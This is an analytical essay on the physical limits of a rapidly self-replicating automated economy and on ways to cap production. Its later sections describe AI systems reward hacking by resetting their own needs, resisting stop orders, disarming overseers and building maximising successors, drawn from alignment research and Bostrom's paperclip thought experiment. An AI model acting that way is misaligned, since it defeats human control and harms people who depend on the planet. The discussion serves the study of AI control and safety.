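In an email to a discussion list, McCluskey (2000) objected that Freitas had assumed the heat would appear where it slowed the robots down. Factories could put the heat somewhere else, such as the deep sea. By Freitas's figures, the oceans could absorb all the energy in the world's living matter and warm by only about 0.02 °C. But to absorb 1.3 PW, machines would have to continuously warm a flow of water about as large as the Gulf Stream off Florida by 10 °C. McCluskey's objection is strong against a heat limit on a short burst of copying.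 For continued production, using the deep sea would only delay the limit, because the heat must eventually leave the planet.

Machines can also tolerate more heat than people can. Grey goo would run out of food if the Earth got hot enough to burn it, but a steelworks could keep running in a climate too hot to grow wheat. The factories would therefore stop at a temperature safe for people only if someone set that limit and could enforce it.

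### Which limit would come first?

The table shows how large the economy could grow before reaching each limit, if its need for energy and materials grew in proportion.

| Limit | Size compared with today | Doublings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oil, by Binder's estimate | 2–3 times | 1–1.6 |
| Copper ore, at present use per unit of output | 7 times | 2.8 |
| Natural gas | 8–10 times | 3–3.3 |
| Heat from fuel or reactors reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 times | 6 |
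| Copper ore, with 90% less copper per unit of output | 70 times | 6.1 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 300 times | 8.2 |

Oil would run short first, but electricity could replace it in most uses. Copper ore would run short next, well before heat or land limited growth, unless engineers replaced most of the copper with aluminium. With that substitution, copper, heat and land would become serious limits within about two doublings of one another. Covering even a sixth of the land with panels would supply only 1 PW, so land would be in short supply long before growth reached the last row of the table. Iron and aluminium in ordinary rock would be the last to limit growth.

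Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to limit the number of robots, because using more energy would eventually make the Earth too hot to live on. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and that each needs 100 watts, like a human body, which allows 100 trillion of them. Sharing out all the remaining copper ore would give each robot 48 grams. They argue that robots could instead be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements, as the human body is. Such robots may be possible eventually, but nobody knows how to build one, and today's robots need copper for their motors and wiring.

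Researchers also disagree about how close the physical limits are. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, says they are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century because the economy is so far from them. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat, rather than data or capital, to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. The review is right about the start of an explosion, since today's waste heat warms the Earth by only a few hundredths of a degree. But growth would run into waste heat long before it reached the limits the review gives as examples, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for a computation. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 16 years.

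The length of the whole sequence depends on the doubling time. An economy that doubled every year would need enough panels to cover all the land after about eight years. At the 18-month doubling time that Binder calculates for solar power with batteries, it would take a little over 12 years. If everything else could somehow keep up with his 16-day power system, it would take about four months.

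## What would people lose along the way?

Factories would compete with people for resources long before the copper ore ran out. People need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, and they must be able to pay for their share or defend it.

### What people already take from the Earth

The world extracted about 100 billion tons of materials in 2020, including crops, timber, fuels, ores, sand and gravel, according to UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, by a United Nations panel on natural resources. Rural 21's *2024 global resource outlook* puts the 1970 total at 30 billion tons. UNEP projects 160 billion tons by 2060 if policy does not change. That is growth of 1.2% a year, about half the average rate of 2.3% that it reports. Slower growth is plausible, since *Global material flows and resource productivity* (Schandl, Marcos‐Martinez and colleagues, 2024) found that extraction had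 been slowing since about 2014.

If extraction doubled every year, it would match that 40-year increase in eight months. After five years it would reach 3.2 trillion tons a year, nearly three times the dry weight of everything alive.

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tons in 2020, the same as all living things without their water. In 1900 such objects weighed only 3% as much as living things. The date of the crossover is uncertain by six years, and counting the water in living things moves it to about 2037. The crossover is also partly symbolic, because people make most of these objects from rock and minerals rather than living matter.

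A newer estimate by Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, also comes to about a trillion tons, growing by 110 million tons a day, or roughly 20 Great Pyramids. They describe the growth since 1900 with the equation

dT/dt = cT,

where *T* is the total mass and *c* is 0.036 a year, which gives a doubling about every 20 years. Growth is exponential partly because excavators, roads and factories help to make more of the same. Galbraith and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the system autonomous, since people still have to build and maintain it. Full automation would remove that condition. For the mass to double every year, *c* would have to be 0.69, about 19 times its present value.

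Today's human-made mass would come to about 7 kilograms per square metre if it were spread evenly over all land. Ten doublings would turn that into a layer of concrete three metres thick. But robots would have no reason to copy houses and motorways, which make up most of the total. Factories, farm buildings and the machinery for manufacturing and construction weigh perhaps 130 billion tons, a figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If only these doubled, then after three doublings they would weigh about as much as everything people have built so far.

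### When would panels reach the fields?

Crops and forestry already cause more than 90% of the biodiversity loss from land use, according to UNEP. A growing machine economy would compete for the same land, mainly to collect energy.

Binder's thin solar panels, described earlier, deliver about 40 watts per square metre. The table shows how much land the panels would cover if energy use kept doubling from today's 20 TW.

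| Doublings | Energy use (TW) | Panels (million km²) | Similar in area to |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.5 | Spain |
| 3 | 160 | 4 | the European Union |
| 4 | 320 | 8 | Australia |
| 5 | 640 | 16 | all the world's cropland |
| 6 | 1,280 | 32 | all the world's pasture |

Deserts and other bare ground outside the ice sheets cover between 20 and 30 million square kilometres. Even if every panel went there first, they would have to spread onto pasture, forest or cropland before the sixth doubling. Solar farms with wide gaps between their rows might yield only 10 watts per square metre, and the spread would then begin two doublings earlier.

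Fields near cities and factories would come under pressure sooner, because distant solar plants take more energy to build and connect. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder calculates that a solar power system with storage takes 2.4 times as much energy to build if it is 1,000 kilometres from its users, and 6.6 times as much at 3,000 kilometres. This makes the middle of the Sahara a less attractive site than it might seem. Nuclear plants would need far less land, but they would bring the heat limit closer.

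Factories would take up less room than their power supply. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, mentions a 5-gigawatt data centre campus planned in Abu Dhabi that would cover 26 square kilometres (10 square miles). Binder's panels would have to cover 125 square kilometres to power it. Van de Graaf says land rarely limits data centres today, which is consistent with these numbers because land would run short only after several more doublings.

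People might also need much less farmland. *Radical Energy Abundance*, whose author runs a company that makes synthetic natural gas from sunlight and air, suggests that solar panels and chemistry could produce most food on 0.1% of the land by 2050. It cites early studies on making starches, proteins and fats from water and air. There would be enough energy, because eight billion people eat about 1 TW of food and Binder's panels on 0.1% of the land would supply 6 TW. The process could therefore waste five-sixths of its power and still feed everyone. But nobody makes food this way on a large scale, and people who gave up their fields would depend on whoever ran the machines.

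### Fresh water

People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year. Farms take most of it, while industry and power plants take roughly 700. If that amount doubled each time output doubled, it would exceed all present withdrawals after three doublings and equal the annual flow of all the world's rivers after six.

That overstates the problem, because industry returns much of its cooling water to rivers, and solar panels don't need any. Machines could also use seawater. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the water people now withdraw would need about 1.6 TW, or 8% of the world's present energy use. Once energy use had doubled three times, the same amount would be 1% of the total. An economy with that much power would not run out of water, but inland villages might still go without if nobody paid to pump it to them.

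Today's conflicts over water are local, and early shortages would probably be local too. Van de Graaf reports that two-thirds of the US data centres built since 2022 are in water-stressed regions, and that disputes have broken out in Arizona, Spain and Singapore. Li (2026), in an essay for the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, describes data centres in and near Chile's Atacama region using water that Indigenous communities and small farmers need. Most of the water that AI uses goes to the power plants that supply its electricity, so switching to solar power would relieve some of this pressure.

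### Waste rock and tailings

Miners process 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper, and almost all of it ends up as tailings, the wet, finely ground waste that mines store behind dams. Copper mining now produces about 4.6 billion tons of tailings a year. Doubling the world's stock of copper would produce at least 160 billion tons, one and a half times as much as all the material people now extract in a year.

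The tailings would still cover little land. Processing all the remaining copper ore, discovered and undiscovered, would leave about a trillion tons of tailings, roughly the weight of everything people have built. Piled 50 metres deep, they would cover some 12,000 square kilometres, less than a ten-thousandth of the world's land. Falling ore grades might double that, and miners would also have to dump the barren rock above the ore.

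For people living near mines, the main dangers are polluted water and failed dams. A dam holding waste from an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. If companies built such dams 30 times as fast as they do now, they would need very good inspectors or a different way of storing the waste.

### The climate

Climate scientists estimate that every trillion tons of carbon people burn warms the Earth by about 1.65 °C. People now burn about 10 billion tons a year. If that doubled annually, they would burn 630 billion tons in six years, enough to add about 1 °C to the roughly 1.4 °C of warming so far. During the seventh year, they would use up the trillion tons of carbon in known fossil fuel reserves. Known and estimated resources hold at least 7.5 trillion tons. Burning them all would add about 12 °C if warming stayed proportional to the carbon burned, but nobody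 can be sure that it would.

An economy that burned fossil fuels would therefore damage the climate badly before it ran out of copper ore in the eighth year. Solar power would avoid nearly all of this warming and leave only the slower problem of waste heat.

### Could machines use up the oxygen?

Critch's story of the production web includes oxygen among the things machines might use up. The air contains about 1,200,000 billion tons of it. Burning a ton of coal uses a little over two tons of oxygen, so burning all 9,600 billion tons of remaining coal would use about 21,000 billion tons.

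| What burns | Oxygen used (billion tons) | Share of the oxygen in the air |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every living thing | 1,500 | 0.1% |
| Known fossil fuel reserves | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| All remaining coal | 21,000 | 1.8% |

Most of that coal is too deep or too poor to mine with present methods, so the last row is an extreme case. Even then, oxygen would fall from 20.9% of the air to about 20.6%. For breathing, this would be like moving 150 metres higher. The carbon dioxide from the same burning would warm the planet by roughly 11 °C.

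Ordinary industry therefore couldn't remove enough oxygen to suffocate people worldwide. Only a system that removed oxygen on purpose, perhaps to stop its machines from rusting, would be a threat. Industrial plants use about 0.7 MJ to separate a kilogram of oxygen from air. A system with 1 PW of power would need 27 years to separate all of it, and people would face more urgent problems long before then. The system would also have to store a million cubic kilometres of liquid oxygen.

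### Losing access while supplies remain

A person can starve beside a full warehouse if the food belongs to someone else. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that this happened in Bengal in 1943. In his account, wartime spending raised the price of rice much faster than farm labourers' wages, and many of them died although the harvest was only a little below normal. Other historians think the shortage was worse than he allowed, but few dispute that who went hungry depended on prices.

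An investment boom in robots could have a similar effect. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* worried that robots would push wages down while the boom pushed up the cost of energy and raw materials. Suppose a family earns $100 a day and spends $40 of it on food and fuel. If its income halves and those prices double, it has only $50 to buy $80 worth of food and fuel. This could happen even if no metal had run out and the shops were full. Binder thinks factories might hire more people while the boom lasted, so wages would hold up for a while and the hardship would come later.

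Land could change hands in the same way. At 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, a hectare of Binder's panels would bring in about $70,000 a year, while a hectare of wheat that yields 3.5 tons at $250 a ton brings in $875. Panels cost more to install than wheat does to sow, but a power company could still pay far more for the field than any farmer could. The owner might be delighted to sell, but a tenant would get nothing, and bread would cost a little more. If land prices doubled every year along with output, a seller who kept the money as cash could buy back only a thirty-second of the field after five years.

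People who refused to sell would need a government willing to protect them. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A state with automated factories and weapons would need neither. He compares this state to an oil state whose rulers can ignore the public. An automated state could take farmland by law or by force, and its people would have little to bargain with.

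Another comment on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* makes the point more bluntly by comparing people to unimportant native animals on a planet where someone is building factories. If the animals are sitting on something useful, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and the economy grows in every case. The comparison assumes that people no longer have any say, although the comment was a reply to someone who had asked about a world where humans kept control. But it does show why growth figures alone would give no warning, since they could look excellent while people were losing their land.

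### Would the machines leave room for people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the bleakest answer in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't reliably choose what a trained AI ends up wanting, that hardly any of the things it might want would require living people, and that nobody could stop an AI much more capable than humanity. Even if the AI didn't hate anyone, its growing industry would make the Earth unliveable, and people would die as a side effect. Summarising Yudkowsky's earlier view in a 2023 essay on Common Dreams, Richard Heinberg wrote that an AI sees living beings as "piles of atoms for which it can find better uses".

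Such an AI would give up little by leaving people the energy they use now, but much more by keeping the planet as they need it. People now use 20 TW, a third of one percent of what solar panels on all the world's land could supply. Leaving today's crops and pasture alone would give up nearly a third of the land, and holding the temperature down would limit the AI's whole industry. An AI with an unbounded objective would have a reason to refuse people even the 20 TW.

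The physical part of this argument is sound, since eight or nine doublings of energy use from fuel or reactors would make much of the Earth too hot for people. The premises about the AI's aims and abilities are much easier to dispute. If people could still switch the machines off after four or five doublings, the Earth would remain liveable.

Ecological writers worry about the damage AI could do even if it never escapes human control. Heinberg starts from the premise that humanity already uses nature faster than nature can recover, and he sees AI as the latest in a series of accelerators that includes money, metal weapons, writing and fossil fuels. Li, writing as a Marxist, argues that competition keeps any one company from limiting its computing, while communities near the mines and data centres suffer the consequences. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste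 of Energy?*, suggests that AI's main use may be to give the fossil fuel industry one last reason to expand.

Heinberg and Li both rely on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Whether greater efficiency raises resource use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If efficiency doubles and the price of the service halves, people buy 2^ε times as much of it, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Resource use then changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1), so it rises by 41% if ε is 1.5 and falls by 29% if ε is 0.5. Computing has behaved like the first case for decades, but food is closer to the second, because people can eat only so much.

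AI's own use of resources is still small. Van de Graaf says data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects them to make up at most about 2% of copper demand by 2030. Li cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026, but the agency now expects them to reach that level in 2030. The ecological argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what AI might help other industries to do. It also rests on fewer assumptions than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because competition and cheap energy already exist. But it doesn't establish that growth would approach a doubling every year, since growth that fast would require machines that can build factories.

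Binder accepts that such machines are possible and still thinks the outcome could be very good. The robots and materials that make drones could make houses and hospitals instead, and robots could cook, clean and drive for people. Forethought similarly expects that cheap robot labour could relieve hunger and disease and let everyone live as comfortably as the very rich do now. Both assume that people keep control of the machines and that their owners share the output, and Binder considers politics a bigger obstacle than physics.

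The land figures support his view of the physics. He thinks a tenfold increase in output would give everyone the life of a wealthy American. That would need about 5 million square kilometres of solar panels, which would fit in the deserts. After about two more doublings, the panels would have to spread beyond the deserts, so an economy that doubled every year would have about two years to stop growing.

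## How could production be given a limit?

People would have little time to invent a limit once output was doubling every year, so they would need one in place beforehand. They could put it into the machines' goals, or into the rules the machines' owners must follow on ore, land and equipment.

### Can a machine be sure it has made a million?

The simplest limit on a machine is a quota, such as one million paperclips. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objected that the machine can never be certain it has made exactly a million, because it might have miscounted or have a faulty memory. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the argument for a machine whose goal is only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made ten, becoming slightly more certain is always worth more to it than stopping. It might keep building cameras, scales and computers forever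 to check its count, without making an eleventh paperclip.

Suppose the machine scores one point if the count is right and nothing if it is wrong. At first there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the count is wrong, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of error. The first recount adds 0.0009 points to the expected score, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The gains never reach zero, so a machine scored on nothing else keeps counting. But if it loses a millionth of a point for each recount, it stops after three, because the fourth would add slightly less than that. The objection therefore holds only if the machine loses no points for using effort and materials.

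One option is to limit the machine's resources as well as its output, for example to two tons of ore, ten megawatt-hours of electricity and one building. The machine could then recount its output repeatedly, but only within those limits. However, it might also keep checking its resource use, and build instruments to measure how much ore it had used. A meter that cuts off the power would be safer than another limit written into the goal, provided the machine can't tamper with the meter.

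A deadline also helps. If the order is for a million paperclips by Friday, nothing the machine does on Saturday can change its score. "As soon as possible" sets no such limit, because the machine could deliver quickly and then check its work forever. A distant deadline helps little, since it leaves the machine plenty of time to build.

A quota that repeats every year might restrain the machine in another way. If the machine seized the world's steel to recheck this year's count, it could provoke people into shutting the factory, and that risk to next year's quota would easily outweigh the tiny chance of a miscount. This argument is good only while people can shut the factory. The machine loses its reason for restraint if they can't, and it has a reason to disarm them first if they only barely can.

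A capped reward can also fail in the opposite direction, by leading the machine to stop working. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simple software agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The agents also had three "needs" that built up over time, and they earned points by relieving them, up to 0.75 points per attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs directly. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only two with it. In a second maze, they learned the task in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it.

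On all 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled for each maze, an agent could score more by finishing the task than by any behaviour that left it unfinished, but the agents failed to learn this and their moves stayed close to random. When each use of the reset lost them 0.1 points, they did the task in every run. A factory controller that could edit its own paperclip counter might fail similarly, making too few paperclips but leaving the ore unused. Some agents also repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pickup relieved a need. The same habit in a factory would be more wasteful, because a factory that melted down its paperclips and remade them could use energy endlessly without exceeding its quota.

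### Aiming for good enough

Satisficing lets the machine accept any plan that is good enough. It changes how the machine chooses, whereas a quota changes what counts as a good result. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), he wanted a model of rational choice that fitted the information and computing power real organisms have.

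A satisficer asked for a million paperclips might pick the first plan that is likely to produce them. That plan could be modest, but a plan to take over the steel industry would also be good enough. The machine could even build a second machine that maximises output, since that would be a reliable way to reach the target.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful version called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a list of actions weighted by how likely each would ordinarily be, for instance by how often people would choose it. It ranks the actions by expected results and picks one at random from the top few percent.

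In a simple example, a human manager is equally likely to think of any of 1,000 plans for running a paperclip plant. Ranked by output, the lowest plan would make 1,000 paperclips a day, the next 2,000, and so on up to a million. The top plan uses factories that copy themselves and would do $10 million of damage, which the ranking doesn't include.

| How the plan is chosen | Average paperclips a day | Chance of the runaway plan | Expected damage |
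|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Like a human manager | 500,500 | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | 950,500 | 1% | $100,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 995,500 | 10% | $1 million |
| Always the best | 1,000,000 | 100% | $10 million |

The top-10% rule achieves most of the extra output with a hundredth of the maximiser's expected damage. Tightening it to the top 1% adds less than 5% to output and multiplies that damage by ten. MIRI reports Taylor's general result that choosing from the top 10% of actions does at most ten times as much damage, on average, as following the ordinary distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold because no action becomes more than ten, or 100, times as likely as it was before.

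A quota can make a quantilizer less likely to choose a runaway plan. Suppose the plant needs only 701,000 paperclips a day and gains nothing from making more. The best 300 plans are then tied. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilizers so that tied actions keep their usual relative probabilities, which here makes all 300 plans equally likely. The chance of choosing the runaway plan falls from one in 100 to one in 300.

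Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which matters for factories because running one means making decisions every day. If a quantilizer picked a new plan daily, a 1% risk each time would add up to 63% over 100 days, compared with about 10% for the human manager. In an online discussion, a Forethought researcher also called training a quantilizer an open problem.

The guarantee is also only as good as the ordinary behaviour that the quantilizer imitates. During an investment boom, most companies would build another factory, so a quantilizer that imitated them probably would too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its own rule when it builds new agents. MIRI suggests that it would avoid handing control to a maximiser if that were bizarre by the standard of the ordinary actions on its list. But building new controllers is ordinary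 for a self-replicating factory, so the designers would have to make sure that every copy had the same rule.

### Charging for side effects

Designers could instead subtract points for damage. If a ton of ore makes 600,000 paperclips worth a point each, a penalty of 500,000 points per ton would not slow the machine at all, because every ton would still bring a profit. A penalty of 700,000 points would stop it from mining anything. To get a moderate amount of mining, the penalty has to rise as mining goes on. If *x* is the number of tons mined, the score could be

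600,000*x* − 300*x*²,

which is highest at 1,000 tons.

This limit applies to one machine. If the number of machines doubled ten times and each copy started its count from zero, the resulting 1,024 machines could mine about a million tons. Quotas have the same problem, so the count must cover the whole system. NASA's lunar factory likewise needed limits on both generations and copies.

Deciding what counts as a side effect is also hard. Designers usually compare the result with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. That works badly among competitors. If a rival would have mined the same ore anyway, the machine's mining counts as no change and brings no penalty. The same can be true of the rival's machine, so both can mine without penalty.

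Alexander Turner and colleagues suggested a different measure, called attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change the machine's ability to pursue other goals. Taking over a steelworks would let a paperclip maker do many new things, so it would carry a large penalty even if the steelworks ran as before. Copying itself would also carry a large penalty. The measure fits the problem well, but the early tests used simple simulated worlds, and applying it to an industry would be a very different task.

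### Would it stop when told to?

A stop order doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much is enough. But a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to resist the order. A machine with a quota has less reason to resist, though if it has made 900,000 of its million paperclips, stopping would still leave it 100,000 short.

One idea is to leave the machine unsure of what people want, so that it treats an order to stop as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses this approach. The machine has less incentive to obey as it becomes more confident that it knows what people want.

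Another approach is to make AIs less willing to risk rebelling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that valued every dollar equally would gamble, because the gamble is worth $50 on average. If its utility were the square root of the money, the certain $40 would be worth 6.3 and the gamble only 5. People might then be able to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, which could make a stop order easier to enforce. But this wouldn't stop expansion that carried no risk, because an AI whose owners approved of each new factory would still gain something from building it.

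The most practical limit for factories may be to let them run only while someone keeps renewing permission. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" is a similar proposal for microscopic machines. The machines don't hold complete instructions and build only by following instructions from a central transmitter, so switching off the transmitter stops them all. Factories could similarly depend on software keys that expire every month. The network in "Autofac", by contrast, keeps running until a condition is met, which never happens.

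An order to stop has to reach nearly every copy of the factory. If it missed ten factories out of a thousand and their number doubled every year, there would be a thousand again in less than seven years. People also have to be willing to give the order. In Critch and Russell's story of the production web, people hesitate because the factories supply almost everything they need, and no design for an off switch can fix that reluctance.

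### Limits on ore, energy and machines

All the limits described so far depend on the owner choosing to install them. If one paperclip company adopts a quota, its competitors can supply the customers it turns away and mine the ore it leaves. Limiting a whole industry therefore requires controlling something that every company needs.

Ownership of ore and land already limits production to some extent. Murphy relied on this in his reply to Alexander, but owners who gain from each sale have little reason to refuse the next one. A government can set a limit on everyone's behalf by issuing permits for a fixed tonnage. If all governments together allowed 30 million tons of new copper a year, the remaining 4.8 billion tons would last 160 years, however fast demand grew. Permits for 1% of the remaining copper each year would allow 48 million tons at first, then gradually less, and would never use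 it all up.

Royalties and taxes restrain growth much less reliably. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the growth rate falls only from 0.788 to 0.643 a year if mining iron, gold, silver and similar ores takes 20 times as much equipment. If oil, gas, coal and every other kind of mining also take 20 times as much, the rate falls to 0.166, and the economy still doubles about every four years. A tax that raised prices by the same amount would probably slow growth less, because it takes money from the companies without using up any machinery. Growth would slow if the government spent the money on hospitals, but might hardly change if it built more factories.

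A tax on copper would encourage companies to switch to aluminium, and the revenue could support people whose wages had fallen. But governments that want to limit production to a particular amount would do better to fix the amount and let the price rise.

A limit on one metal also tends to shift mining elsewhere. Energy has no substitute, so a cap on energy use would be harder to get around. A world cap of 200 terawatts, for example, would allow ten times today's output at present efficiency. Output could still grow under the cap if efficiency improved.

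Governments could also cap the number of machines that make other machines, but they would struggle to decide which ones to count. An ordinary machine shop already makes parts for machine tools, and no single device in a self-replicating factory copies itself. A licence requirement for each new plant that makes robots, machine tools or chips would be easier to define. So would a rule that no automated company may make all its own parts, which would allow its suppliers to halt its growth.

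### Who can limit mining on the seabed?

The deep seabed shows how permits work when no country owns the ore. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national waters, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, manages both for about 170 members. A company needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract from the Authority. Exploration contracts for nodules run for 15 years. An applicant has traditionally had to identify two areas of equal value, so that the Authority could keep one for developing countries or for its own future mining company.

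The original treaty limited seabed production to protect mines on land, and tied the limit largely to 60% of the growth in the world's nickel consumption. Industrial countries disliked the mining rules, and a 1994 agreement removed the limit. It would have done little against runaway production, because it would have risen whenever the factories used more nickel.

Commercial mining under the Authority can't begin without mining rules. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules, but the Authority missed the deadline. In July 2026 the Authority's council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration deal, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The delay has worked as a temporary ban, although not all members wanted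 one.

The United States never ratified the treaty. A 1980 US law lets American companies apply to mine in international waters, and the United States treats such mining as a freedom of the high seas. The Authority says nobody may mine there outside its rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, applied under the US law through its American subsidiary.

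Other companies have followed. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June 2026 that its exploration application had passed an early check by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). Conservation groups sued NOAA in September for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application. In the press release *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), one of the groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses the agency of withholding environmental studies and other material that the public had a right to review. The Metals Company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that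 morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The Authority's limit has therefore held only for companies that could not ask another government for a permit. The Authority's members could still make mining under an American permit less profitable by refusing to buy or process the metal.

Clear ownership would not necessarily produce more restraint, because a government that can limit mining may prefer to encourage it. Later in November, the United States awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration in federal waters, where it has full control over the minerals. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

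Antarctica is a more hopeful case. A 1991 agreement bans mining there, and the countries that signed it have kept to it. But mining under thick ice would be extremely expensive, so they have had little reason to break the ban.

### Would someone always say yes?

Binder argues that the temptation to allow automated production would be too strong for a ban to last. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the whole United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder concludes that someone would break the ban, because the reward for doing so would never go away.

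The seabed dispute supports him, since one willing government was enough to open a second route. But that government was the United States, and a small country would find it harder to go its own way because other countries would have time to respond. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's industry breaks a ban and doubles its output every year while everyone else stands still. It needs nearly seven years to catch up with the rest of the world combined. If the others notice after two years and start doubling too, its output is 4% of today's world total and theirs is 99%, and that ratio stays the same from then on. The country is four times richer by then, which makes breaking the ban a strong temptation, but it can't expect to dominate anyone.

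They would probably notice. A hidden sector with a thousandth of the world's energy use would need 20 gigawatts, or about 500 square kilometres of even the thin solar panels that Binder describes. At a tenth of world energy use, the panels would cover 50,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Denmark. Mines, smelters and power lines would also show up in satellite pictures. Inspectors might struggle to tell an automated steelworks from an ordinary one, but they could measure how fast it was growing.

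Large countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to a country that broke the agreement. One Dutch company, ASML, has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few firms make nearly all of those chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty would also put large clusters of chips under international monitoring, though its purpose is to prevent superintelligence rather than to limit factories. Chip controls would weaken over time. A country might already have enough chips to start, many factory machines can use older chips, and a growing industrial sector could eventually learn to make its own.

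A cap might also last longer than the complete ban Binder considers. Forethought expects huge incentives to allow an industrial explosion, and a ban would require poor countries to give up all of its benefits. A cap at ten times today's output, with a share for each country, would give poor countries most of those benefits. Governments would then have much less to gain for their own people by cheating, although they could still want more weapons.

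Neither inspections nor chip controls would help much if the United States or China refused to take part. Each is large enough to make its own rules and for its growth to alarm the other. In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. If they are right, neither country could safely let the other's economy grow to twice the size of its own. They also consider whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in building up industry.

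The same fear could make both countries willing to accept inspections, since neither could be sure of winning the race. They would need to agree early, because a country with a large lead would have much less reason to sign. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.
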